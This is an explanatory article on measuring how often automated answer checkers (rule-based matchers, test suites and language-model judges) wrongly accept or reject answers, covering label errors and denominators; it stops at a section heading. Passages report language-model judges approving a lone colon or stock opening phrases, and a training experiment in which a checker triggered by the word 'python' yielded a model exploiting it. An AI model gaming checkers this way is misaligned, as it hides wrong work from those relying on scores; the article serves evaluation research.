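# Measuring how often automated answer checkers are wrong: false-positive rates, false-negative rates and their denominators

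## What an answer checker does and how it can be wrong

An automated answer checker is a program or machine-learning model that accepts or rejects an answer. Researchers use checkers to score benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing AI models), developers use them to reward a model during training, and teachers use them to mark students' work. Checkers are also called verifiers, graders or judges. A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Researchers can measure how often each error happens, but most of the difficulty lies in specifying the denominator, which is the number of answers the error count is divided by.

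Most checkers take the same kinds of input and return the same kind of output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, write a checker as a function V(x, y, y\*), where x is the question, y is the output being checked, and y\* is a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests. The function returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Correctness is not an input, so the checker computes some relation between y and y\*. It makes an error when that relation holds for an incorrect output or fails to hold for a correct one.

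### From an output to a verdict

Suppose a model is asked, "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?", and the reference answer is 1/2. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and ends with "so the probability is 0.5." *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a typical mathematics checker, which extracts a piece of the text, normalises it and compares it with the reference. The function names in ModelScope's open-source *trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* module match these three steps: `extract_answer`, `strip_string` and `math_equal`.

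The extraction step has to pull "0.5" out of the sentence. Some checkers look only inside a fixed marker, such as the `\boxed{}` command of the typesetting language LaTeX, so a correct answer outside the box never reaches the comparison step. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation removes differences in form that don't change the mathematical meaning. The matcher that came with MATH, which AG2's *is_equiv* page documents, ignores superfluous LaTeX and differences in the formatting of units, fractions and square roots. Some versions of this normaliser contain a hand-written line that converts the string "0.5" to one half. That line handles the coin question, but it doesn't convert 0.25 to 1/4, so matching those two depends entirely on the last step.

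A checker that compares answers character by character rejects "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Comparing the answers as numbers avoids this error. A checker can also parse both answers into algebraic expressions and test whether they are equivalent, which works for answers with variables too. Hugging Face's open-source checker, *Math-Verify*, does this with the computer-algebra library SymPy. A looser comparison produces fewer false negatives but can accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's audit allowed numbers to differ by one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000.

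Xin rewrote known answers without changing their value and ran the rewrites through four checkers. On 1,725 rewrites between fraction and decimal forms, a string-based matcher rejected 25.4% and one configuration of Math-Verify rejected 19.1%. Both tested configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when followed by a full stop. These percentages show which kinds of rewrite the matchers handle badly, but they don't measure how often the matchers fail in ordinary use, because real models do not produce these variants in the proportions that Xin chose.

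### Three kinds of checker

The coin question needs an answer matcher, which compares a short final answer with a key. Matchers take little compute and give the same result each time. When they are wrong, it is mostly because they reject a correct answer written in a form the programmer didn't think of. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based matcher with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

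Computer code usually has no single right text to match, so the checker runs the program against a test suite. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real repair tasks from open-source Python projects, works this way. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. The checker then runs tests that failed before the repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. It accepts the change only if every test passes.

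Tests can reject correct solutions by requiring details that the task never specified. One task in the benchmark asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, of which 59.4% had material faults in the tests or the description. OpenAI picked those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently over 64 runs, so the figure cannot be applied to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. It is also a share of tasks, not a false-negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a checker rejects.

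Tests can also demand too little. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the successor benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, again found overly strict tests, but it also found tests that cover so little that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, low coverage was the fault human reviewers chose most often. The figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents under human supervision. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in some way and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

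The third kind of checker is a language model that reads the output, usually next to a reference, and gives a verdict. The model can recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equivalent without a rule written for that case, but the text being checked can influence the verdict. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. They also describe an experiment in which isolated symbols and stock opening phrases raised average false-positive rates to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for o1, both models from 2024. Some checkers combine different kinds. For example, Hazy Research's *math500* code uses a language model first and falls back on extraction and normalisation if that fails.

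Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends on what it tests and who built it, and much less on the family it belongs to. It is reasonable to guess at first that matchers reject too much and judges accept too much, but there are exceptions. The language-model checker that Gupta and Joshi compared with a rule-based matcher on MATH-500 had 33.6% false positives, but it also had 16.2% false negatives, more than the matcher. Their survey also includes a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, and a set of tests written by language models, 61.9% of which were defective and rejected the reference solution itself. Anyone who wants to know a particular checker's errors has to measure them.

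### The two-by-two table

Measuring how often a checker is wrong requires a set of outputs, each labeled correct or wrong by a source other than the checker. If the checker returns a verdict of accept or reject for each output, there are four possible combinations of label and verdict. A checker may also crash or time out and return no verdict, which these combinations don't cover.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are correct, and the checker sorts them as follows.

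| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled correct** | 720 (true positives) | 80 (false negatives) | 800 |
| **Labelled wrong** | 4 (false positives) | 196 (true negatives) | 200 |
| **Total** | 724 | 276 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of false positives divided by all outputs labelled wrong:

FPR = P(accept | wrong) = 4 / (4 + 196) = 2%

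The false-negative rate (FNR) is the number of false negatives divided by all outputs labelled correct:

FNR = P(reject | correct) = 80 / (80 + 720) = 10%

The vertical bar means "given that". Each rate is calculated within one row of the table, so the two rates have different denominators, and neither is 1,000. This model produced four times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so the false negatives outnumber the false positives by twenty to one even though the FNR is only five times the FPR. Dividing the false positives by the 724 acceptances gives the false discovery rate, and dividing the false negatives by the 276 rejections gives the false omission rate.

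### Which outcome counts as "positive"

So far, "positive" has meant that the checker accepted the output. For people who think of a checker as a fault detector, it is just as natural for "positive" to mean that the checker flagged a defect. A false positive is then a correct output flagged as defective, and the two errors trade names. With the same verdicts, the checker in the table would have an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 2%.

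A reader can tell which verdict a paper counts as positive from its definition, in words or symbols, rather than from the label. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes false negatives as "rejecting correct answers" and false positives as "accepting incorrect ones". It defines the false-positive rate as the probability that the observed reward is 1 when the true reward is 0, so acceptance is the positive verdict. The Greek letters are less helpful because their subscripts and superscripts follow different conventions. Cai and colleagues write the false-positive rate as ρ₀, after the true reward of 0, while Gupta and Joshi write the same quantity as ρ⁺, after the positive verdict.

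If a paper doesn't define its terms, readers can often infer its convention from its arithmetic or from a worked example. If the paper reports both the number of false positives and the false-positive rate, dividing the number by the rate gives the denominator. This should match the number of wrong outputs under the usage here, and the number of correct outputs under the reverse usage. Cai and colleagues describe a checker that rejects 12/36 when the key has 1/3, and they call this a false negative, which matches the usage here.

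### Why the two errors cost different things

In benchmark scoring, false negatives lower a model's score and false positives raise it. The model in the table answered 80% of the questions correctly and would receive a score of 72.4%. With the same checker, a perfect model would score 90% on average, and a model that got everything wrong would score 2%. False negatives therefore lower scores most near the top of the scale, where strong models are. The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, when OpenAI began the audit to find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or the benchmark.

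Training is different because the model adapts to the checker. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one question, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If the checker rejects every correct answer in the group, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Cai and colleagues therefore associate false negatives with slow learning. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, so training can make the model more likely to give that answer.

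Gupta and Joshi report an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues made the checker give a false positive in response to the word "python". The trained model answered 0.6% of the tasks correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a clean checker. Random errors also affect training differently depending on whether they are mostly false positives or false negatives. In a code-generation study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, the FPR and FNR added up to 70% in each of two training runs. The run with mostly false negatives scored 16.0 and the run with mostly false positives scored 14.6, compared with 20.8 for training with clean rewards.

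In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023) studied an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Students read short pieces of Python and explained in plain English what the code did. An automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong, using a simple statistical model of its words and word pairs. The grader was about 87% accurate, and earlier work had found no detectable difference between its accuracy and that of the course's teaching assistants.

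The researchers analysed 29 interviews and 36 online surveys. Each participant answered practice questions, saw their marks together with model answers, and later answered a slightly altered version of every question, for example with "less than" changed to "greater than". To make sure that marking errors occurred, the researchers set two questions to be always marked right and two to be always marked wrong, whatever the student had written. Participants learned this only at the end. Team members judged by hand whether each answer was actually correct. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how a wrong mark changed the chance of success on the later question, adjusting for the student, the question, its position, the student's confidence and the grade the student expected.

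Marking wrong answers right harmed students in both settings. Among interviewees whose first answer was wrong, the predicted chance of a correct later answer was 40.3% when the grader marked the first answer wrong and 28.8% when the grader marked it right. In the survey, the chances were 37.2% and 16.3%. Students who were told they were right spent less time on the feedback, and many who did read it still would not admit that their answer was wrong.

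Marking correct answers wrong did less consistent harm. In the survey, the predicted chance of later success fell from 67.0% to 36.3%, though that estimate is based on only 19 such cases. In the interviews, it fell from 67.1% to 61.7%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that having to talk through each mark may have protected the interviewees. The kind of harm also differed. In 22 of the 23 cases where a student got the later question wrong after an undeserved rejection, the answer still showed a correct understanding of the code. Most of these students had reworded a good explanation and made it too vague to pass.

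Because the experimenters fixed the marks, the study does not measure how often the grader is wrong. The interviews contain 50 false positives among 144 wrong answers, or 35%, but that rate is a result of the experimental design. The study also covers only one course and one rather primitive grader, and the students who wrote wrong answers were not a random group. Still, the evidence on false positives agrees across both settings, and Li and colleagues advise teachers whose goal is mastery to reduce false positives first. The course's own instructors had done the opposite, because students complained about undeserved rejections and rarely noticed undeserved passes. In the paper, the instructors choose "to reduce FPs", which is almost certainly a slip for "FNs", since reducing false positives is not the opposite of the advice.

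## Where the correctness labels come from

Researchers calculate an error rate by comparing a checker's verdicts with labels, so mistakes in the labels affect the rate. In the Illinois programming course, members of the research team read each student's answer and decided whether it was correct. Other researchers take their labels from an answer key, a language model, or the way they built the test case. Each method leads to its own kind of mistake, and the labels don't always record the same thing.

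### Three meanings of "correct"

A label can record that the answer is true, that it matches the reference, or that valid reasoning led to it. Suppose a model is given 16/64 to simplify, and the answer key has 1/6 as a misprint for 1/4. The model cancels the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom and gets 1/4. This answer is true, but it doesn't match the key, and the reasoning is invalid because cancelling a shared digit gives the right value here only by luck.

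| What the label records | Label with the misprinted key | Label with the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | correct | correct |
| The answer matches the reference | wrong | correct |
| Valid reasoning led to the answer | wrong | wrong |

An ordinary answer matcher rejects this output as long as the key contains the misprint. The rejection is a false negative if the label records whether the answer is true, but a true negative if it records whether the answer matches the key. Once someone corrects the key, the matcher accepts the output, which is a false positive if the label records whether the reasoning is valid. Gupta and Joshi point out that designers are already making a choice when they judge by the final answer. Two correct audits of the same checker on the same outputs can therefore produce different error rates if their labels record different things.

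Labels for reasoning are the hardest to apply consistently. One grading prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) lists grounds for rejecting a proof, including a logical error anywhere, a missing case, and a theorem applied without verifying its hypotheses. A proof of a true statement can fail on all of these. Another prompt adds "an unjustified leap", and careful graders can disagree about how large a gap between two steps must be to count as one. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgements on individual solution steps.

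Many benchmarks avoid the difficulty by labelling only final answers and choosing problems that are hard to guess. The research organisation Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. Its reviewers check that shortcuts and pattern matching generally can't replace real understanding. *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, by Pappas, quotes a statement in which FrontierMath's developers also argued that the models' low accuracy showed that guessing failed on the great majority of problems. That argument works only while scores are low, because a high score could come from sound reasoning or from successful guessing, and final-answer labels can't distinguish the two.

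### When the reference is wrong

Faults in FrontierMath also survived expert review. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

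The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest group, for a total of 147 of the original 350. A broader definition of error could explain some of the difference from the earlier figure of 1 in 20, but the earlier reviews clearly missed many errors.

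The changelog doesn't separate wrong reference answers from faulty problem statements, so 42% is not the share of wrong answers in the key. On this benchmark, models submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often an integer, which leaves little formatting for a checker to misread. But even a perfect matcher will reject a correct answer if the key is wrong.

Bad labels can also mislead research about training. Shao and colleagues assembled a dataset of supposedly incorrect answers by the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used them as the key when training a model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that of a model trained with the proper key, which suggested that the quality of the key hardly mattered. Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the dataset in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers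 were correct, a figure that Gupta and Joshi cite.

Zhu and Kang first read a random sample of 20 answers labelled wrong and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the equivalence check had missed a correct answer written in a different format. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 look for matches that Math-Verify had missed. They excluded 16.4% of the dataset and kept 12,769 problems. A model trained on the remaining data scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, so the correct answers mislabelled as wrong seem to have inflated the earlier result.

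"Proved correct" is a little too strong for the 16.4%. Zhu and Kang wanted to remove every correct answer and accepted losing some wrong ones. If GPT-5 Pro put an invalid answer on a list, any answer that matched it was removed too. But the true share could also be higher. If only 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample is too small to give a better estimate, but it is a reason to treat 16.4% as approximate.

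### People and language models as labellers

People disagree even about short factual answers. In 1999, the US standards institute NIST ran TREC-8, an evaluation of text-retrieval systems that included a question-answering track. Three assessors independently judged the answer strings for each question, and an adjudicator examined every string on which they disagreed. The majority opinion became the label unless it was inconsistent across strings or the assessors hadn't followed the rules.

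Independent judgements can remove most careless mistakes. If each assessor is wrong about 5% of the strings, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about only 0.7% of them:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

However, assessors who share a misconception make the same mistakes, and an adjudicator who reviews only disagreements never sees an answer that all three misjudged. This is a bigger problem for difficult mathematics than for simple facts, because several experts can miss a subtle error for the same reason.

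It takes less work to have one person propose a label and another review it. Zhu and Kang did this with 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. One author proposed a correction, a second verified it, and another settled disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%, and had only two disagreements. There may have been so few because the corrections were good, but a reviewer who starts from a colleague's proposal may also overlook a fault that someone working from the question alone would have found.

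Annotators can also label an output by judging only whether it is equivalent to the reference answer, which is usually easier than solving the problem. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) used such labels to compare Math-Verify with OpenAI's model o3 on answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Of the 168 collected cases where the two checkers disagreed, o3 was right in 158 (94.05%). This is good evidence that o3 was the better checker for these answers, but the percentage is not its overall accuracy, because the collection leaves out cases where both checkers were right or both were wrong. The labels also can't reveal wrong reference answers, because the annotators treated the references as correct.

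Language models can label far more cases than people can, and researchers often check a sample of those labels by hand. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of GPT-5's judgements, added the patterns behind its mistakes to the prompt, and ran it again with a new sample. After two rounds, they found no mistakes in the last 100 judgements. The new sample mattered because a prompt revised to fix particular mistakes will probably do well on the cases that revealed them. They checked GPT-5's judgements of equivalence but not the lists of valid answers that GPT-5 Pro had written.

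When the checker under test is itself a language model, it may accept the same wrong answers as the labeller, and the audit then records those answers as true positives. Adding more models to the labelling panel may help less than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

### Labels fixed by construction

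Researchers can avoid judging each case by generating cases whose labels follow from how they were made. Xin does this in a September 2026 audit by adapting metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the right result. Metamorphic tests of language models usually change the question given to the model, but Xin changes the answer given to the checker.

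Correctness labels can come from rewriting a reference answer according to a rule. If the rule preserves meaning, as when it turns 1/2 into 0.5, the rewritten answer is equivalent to the reference, and a checker that rejects it has produced what Xin calls a certified false negative. If the rule changes the meaning, for example by adding 1 to an integer, the rewritten answer is wrong, and a checker that accepts it has produced a certified false positive. Neither label requires a human assessor or a stronger model.

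Xin started from 4,990 reference answers: 2,990 came from existing mathematics datasets, and Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the existing answers. The audit used 43 transformations and four checkers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Two checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX and the other reading plain expressions. The third was a string matcher derived from the DeepSeek-Math code. The fourth was a cascade that compares the text first, then the numerical values, then the algebra. The audit is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so its results need replication, but Xin has released the transformations and the individual verdicts.

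The four checkers are not all meant to handle the same forms. A string matcher, for example, may be designed to receive a final answer that another program has already extracted, so its rejection of an answer inside a `\boxed{}` command shouldn't be called a defect. Xin therefore drew up a "contract", a table of the forms each checker is meant to handle, and counted a rejection as an error only if the contract listed that form for that checker. Xin excluded some classes of input, including boxed answers, from the error counts altogether because whether a checker should accept them depends on the contract. The acceptance rates listed for boxed answers range from 0% to 75.1%.

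The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites within their contracts. Xin describes this as a spread on identical inputs, but the checkers were scored on different numbers of rewrites because their contracts differ. Xin reports the excluded rewrites separately, so the last column below adds them back and compares all four checkers on the same 31,266 rewrites.

| Checker | Rewrites within contract | Accepted within contract | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
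|---|---|---|---|
| String matcher | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The string matcher loses its lead because its contract did not cover sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every rewrite of both kinds. The cascade moves narrowly ahead, and it fell short only on rewrites for which it returned no verdict.

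The contract is a matter of judgement. Whoever writes it decides which rejections count, and a generous contract can make a poor checker look good. Xin accepts that the assignments are a judgement call but replies that others can contest the published contract. Publication does let anyone who disagrees recalculate the rates, but it doesn't make the original assignments right. Which rate to use also depends on the purpose. A programmer looking for bugs in the string matcher has good reason to leave out forms that it was never meant to handle. Someone choosing a checker for training should count those forms if the model is likely to produce them, because the model loses its reward whether or not the checker was meant to handle them.

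The acceptance rates also depend on how many rewrites of each kind the audit contains. Changes to whitespace and punctuation account for half of the equivalent rewrites and for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's rejections. Without these changes, the LaTeX configuration's acceptance rate would rise from 79.9% to about 97%. The rates also depend on the choice of reference answers. When Xin leaves out the 2,000 generated answers, the rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade (88.3%) overtakes the string matcher (87.8%), although Xin writes that the ordering is preserved.

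A more reliable result is that the two Math-Verify configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the 31,266 equivalent rewrites. All of these pairs had the same label, so one configuration was wrong wherever the two disagreed. This makes a benchmark score calculated with Math-Verify hard to interpret unless the developers report which configuration they used.

Labelling answers by construction still requires some judgement about what is correct. Xin includes 2,062 unreduced fractions among the equivalent rewrites, so 12/36 counts as a correct form of 1/3, but elsewhere gives unreduced fractions as an example of "mathematical non-equivalences". The two numbers are equal, but 12/36 is a wrong answer to a question that asks for a fraction in lowest terms. Whether a rewrite preserves correctness can therefore depend on the question, which a rule based only on the reference answer doesn't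 take into account.

The labels also don't show whether the reference is true. If g is wrong, an equivalent rewrite of g is wrong as well, but the audit still labels it correct. This doesn't matter when testing the comparison step, which only has the reference to compare against. But labeling answers by construction could not have found the faults in FrontierMath.

### How label errors change the measured rates

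Suppose that a share e of the cases labelled wrong are in fact correct. The checker accepts the truly wrong cases at its real false-positive rate, and it accepts the mislabelled ones at the rate for correct outputs, which is 1 − FNR. The measured rate is the weighted average of the two:

measured FPR = (1 − e) × FPR + e × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a checker never accepts a wrong answer and rejects 5% of correct ones, and 2% of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct. Among 1,000 answers labelled wrong, 20 are correct, and the checker accepts 19 of them. Its measured false-positive rate is therefore 1.9%, although its true rate is 0%.

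The mirror case is a share d of the cases labelled correct that are in fact wrong:

measured FNR = (1 − d) × FNR + d × (1 − FPR)

If d is also 2%, the same checker has a measured FNR of 6.9% instead of 5%. The checker correctly rejects wrong answers that were labelled correct, and the audit counts those rejections as errors.

Rearranging the first formula gives the size of the distortion:

measured FPR − FPR = e × (1 − FPR − FNR)

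The distortion in the FNR has the same form, with d in place of e. Label errors therefore add most to the measured rates of the best checkers, for which 1 − FPR − FNR is close to 1. An auditor with good estimates of e and d can reverse the effect, because the two formulas together give:

1 − FPR − FNR = (1 − measured FPR − measured FNR) / (1 − e − d)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.912 / 0.96, or 0.95. Multiplying this by e gives 1.9%, and subtracting that from the measured FPR gives the true rate of zero.

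The share e can be much larger than the labeller's own error rate. In the earlier table of 1,000 outputs, 800 were correct and 200 were wrong. If a labeller mislabels just 1% of the correct outputs and makes no other mistakes, 8 correct outputs are counted with the 200 wrong ones, and e is 8/208, or 3.8%. This raises the checker's measured FPR from 2% to 5.4%. If the model had answered 950 questions correctly, the same 1% would make e about 16%. As models improve, labels that were once accurate enough for measuring false positives can become too inaccurate.

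These formulas assume that the checker treats mislabelled cases like any other cases with the same true status, which often isn't true. If e is the 16.4% that Zhu and Kang excluded, a checker with no false positives and an FNR of 5% would have a measured FPR of 15.6%. But some of those answers were mislabelled because an equivalence check couldn't parse their format, and a similar checker would probably reject them too, which would bring its measured FPR below 15.6%. Its measured FNR would also be too low, because correct answers in formats it can't parse would be missing from the cases labelled correct. In the extreme case, where the checker's own verdicts serve as the labels, both measured rates are zero whatever its true error rates are.

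A direct way to find label errors is to have people re-examine the apparent false positives, of which there are only 19 in the example with 1,000 cases labelled wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, that counted a false positive when the original tests accepted a program and a larger test set rejected it. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. Re-examining only the disagreements introduces a bias, because it can remove errors wrongly attributed to the checker but can't find wrong answers that both the labeller and the checker accepted. To find those, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the cases where the label and the verdict agree.

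## One count of errors, several denominators

Even when every label is right, an error rate depends on the choice of denominator. The checker in the two-by-two table made 80 false negatives on 1,000 outputs, which a paper could correctly report as 8%, 10% or 29%. Authors sometimes call all three the "false-negative rate", so two published rates can differ widely even when the checkers behave the same way.

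### The possible denominators

The first three rows of the table below come from the earlier example. For the last two, suppose that the 1,000 outputs are four answers to each of 250 problems, and that the 80 false negatives occur on 40 of those problems. Suppose also that an auditor picks 60 rejected outputs that look suspicious and finds that 36 of them are correct.

| Denominator | Calculation | Result | Usual name |
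|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% | none |
| Outputs labelled correct | 80 / 800 | 10.0% | false-negative rate (FNR) |
| Rejected outputs | 80 / 276 | 29.0% | false omission rate |
| Problems | 40 / 250 | 16.0% | none |
| Audited rejections | 36 / 60 | 60.0% | none |

Which figure to use depends on the question. To see how errors change a benchmark score, a reader needs them as a share of all outputs. In the example, false negatives lower the model's score by 8 points and false positives raise it by 0.4. A developer who wants to know how often the checker rejects correct answers needs the FNR. Someone deciding whether to trust a rejection needs the false omission rate. Anyone who plans to reuse accepted outputs, for instance as training data, needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, here 4/724 or 0.6%.

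Machine-learning papers often report the complements of these rates. If acceptance is the positive verdict, precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, or 1 − FNR. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based mathematics checkers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93, so at most 1% of accepted answers were wrong, and the checkers rejected an average of 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general-science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58, which is an FNR of 42% to 65%. Neither precision nor recall is the complement of the false-positive rate (FPR), so a paper that reports only these two numbers doesn't directly state the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

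### How the base rate changes the figures

Suppose a weaker model answers the same questions, and only 20% of its outputs are correct instead of 80%. The same checker still has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10%.

| | 80% of outputs correct | 20% of outputs correct |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 80 | 20 |
| False positives | 4 | 16 |
| Rejected outputs | 276 | 804 |
| Accepted outputs | 724 | 196 |
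| False omission rate | 29.0% | 2.5% |
| False discovery rate | 0.6% | 8.2% |
| All errors as a share of all outputs | 8.4% | 3.6% |

With the weaker model, the false omission rate falls by a factor of more than ten and the false discovery rate rises by about the same factor, although the checker is the same. There are fewer correct outputs to reject by mistake and many more wrong outputs to reject properly, so a rejection is much more likely to be right. An acceptance is less likely to be right, because there are fewer correct outputs to accept and many more wrong ones to accept by mistake. The overall error rate also changes, because most outputs are now wrong and this checker does better on wrong outputs than on correct ones.

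If p is the base rate, the share of outputs that are correct, then:

false omission rate = p × FNR / [p × FNR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)]

false discovery rate = (1 − p) × FPR / [(1 − p) × FPR + p × (1 − FNR)]

For this checker, the first formula gives a value above 50% when p is above about 91%, which means that most of the outputs the checker rejects are correct. A team that tests the same checker on successive models could therefore see its false omission rate rise and conclude that the checker was getting worse, when only the models had changed.

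Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are correct. With a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.99, the FPR is 3.6% if 80% of outputs are correct, but about 17% if 95% are. Wrong outputs are so rare in the second case that the checker can accept about a sixth of them while 99% of the outputs it accepts are still correct.

The FNR and FPR are calculated without the base rate, so they are more useful than figures that include it when comparing different sets of outputs. But both can vary with the model and the problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The same checker rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. The table holds both rates fixed to isolate the arithmetic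 effect of the base rate, but with a real checker, a new model may change the rates as well.

### A false omission rate under another name

The denominator of one frequently repeated figure, 38%, changed from one paper to the next. The figure comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied the false negatives of Prime Verifier, a rule-based mathematics checker that is common in reinforcement-learning software. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a dataset of more than 250,000 problems with reference answers. They kept only the 226,000 responses that had a final answer in a `\boxed{}` command and that Prime Verifier had rejected.

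Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, compared each rejected response with the reference answer. Xu and colleagues counted a false negative only when both models judged the response correct. They found 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation. For example, one reference answer was the sentence "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the boxed answer was only "stopped".

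The labels look fairly good. Xu and colleagues checked a random 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. Correct responses that either model missed stayed among the other 139,000, which the sample didn't cover, so the real share could well be higher than 38.5%.

The denominator is the number of rejected outputs, which makes 38.5% a false omission rate. Xu and colleagues describe it that way in the body of the paper, but their abstract says that "over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives", and the machine-learning conference ICML lists *TinyV* with the same wording. This can't be right, because the model generated more than a million responses, and 38% of a million is 380,000, which is more than all the rejected responses in the audit. The 87,000 false negatives were less than 9% of the responses generated.

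In their text, Cai and colleagues correctly describe the result as a share of the responses that a rule-based system had flagged as incorrect. But in the caption of their first figure, they write of false negatives "reaching 38% rates". Xin then cites Cai and colleagues, not the original study, for "Reported false-negative rates near 38%". Gupta and Joshi, who consulted the original study, give the 38.5% with the correct denominator.

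Xin measured false-negative rates on rewrites of correct answers and calls them a lower bound on the 38%, arguing that real outputs contain further kinds of difficulty. But the 38% is a false omission rate, and a false-negative rate can't be a lower bound on it unless the base rate is known. The plain-expression configuration of Math-Verify also rejected 46.2% of Xin's rewrites within its contract, which is more than 38%.

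The false omission rate and the FNR both have the false negatives as their numerator. The false omission rate's denominator adds the true negatives to them, while the FNR's adds the true positives, so the two rates are equal only when the checker correctly accepts as many outputs as it correctly rejects. An FNR of 38.5% on these responses would mean that Prime Verifier accepted only about 139,000 correct ones out of more than a million generated. Most of the remaining responses would then have had no boxed answer, which is hard to believe.

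A checker's FNR can be much lower than its false omission rate when most of the answers it checks are correct. The checker in the 1,000-output example has an FNR of 10%, but its false omission rate would be 38.5% on a model that answered 86% of the questions correctly. Xu and colleagues' result therefore does not show that Prime Verifier rejects more than a third of correct answers. The problem is not necessarily small, however, since the FNR could also be well above 10%.

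Comparisons within the study have the same weakness. Xu and colleagues find the highest share of false negatives, over 50%, among problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics. Prime Verifier may handle that collection's answer formats especially badly. But the model may also find school problems easier than the olympiad problems elsewhere in the dataset. In that case, a larger share of the model's rejected responses would be correct even if the checker's FNR were the same everywhere.

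### What labelling only one verdict leaves unknown

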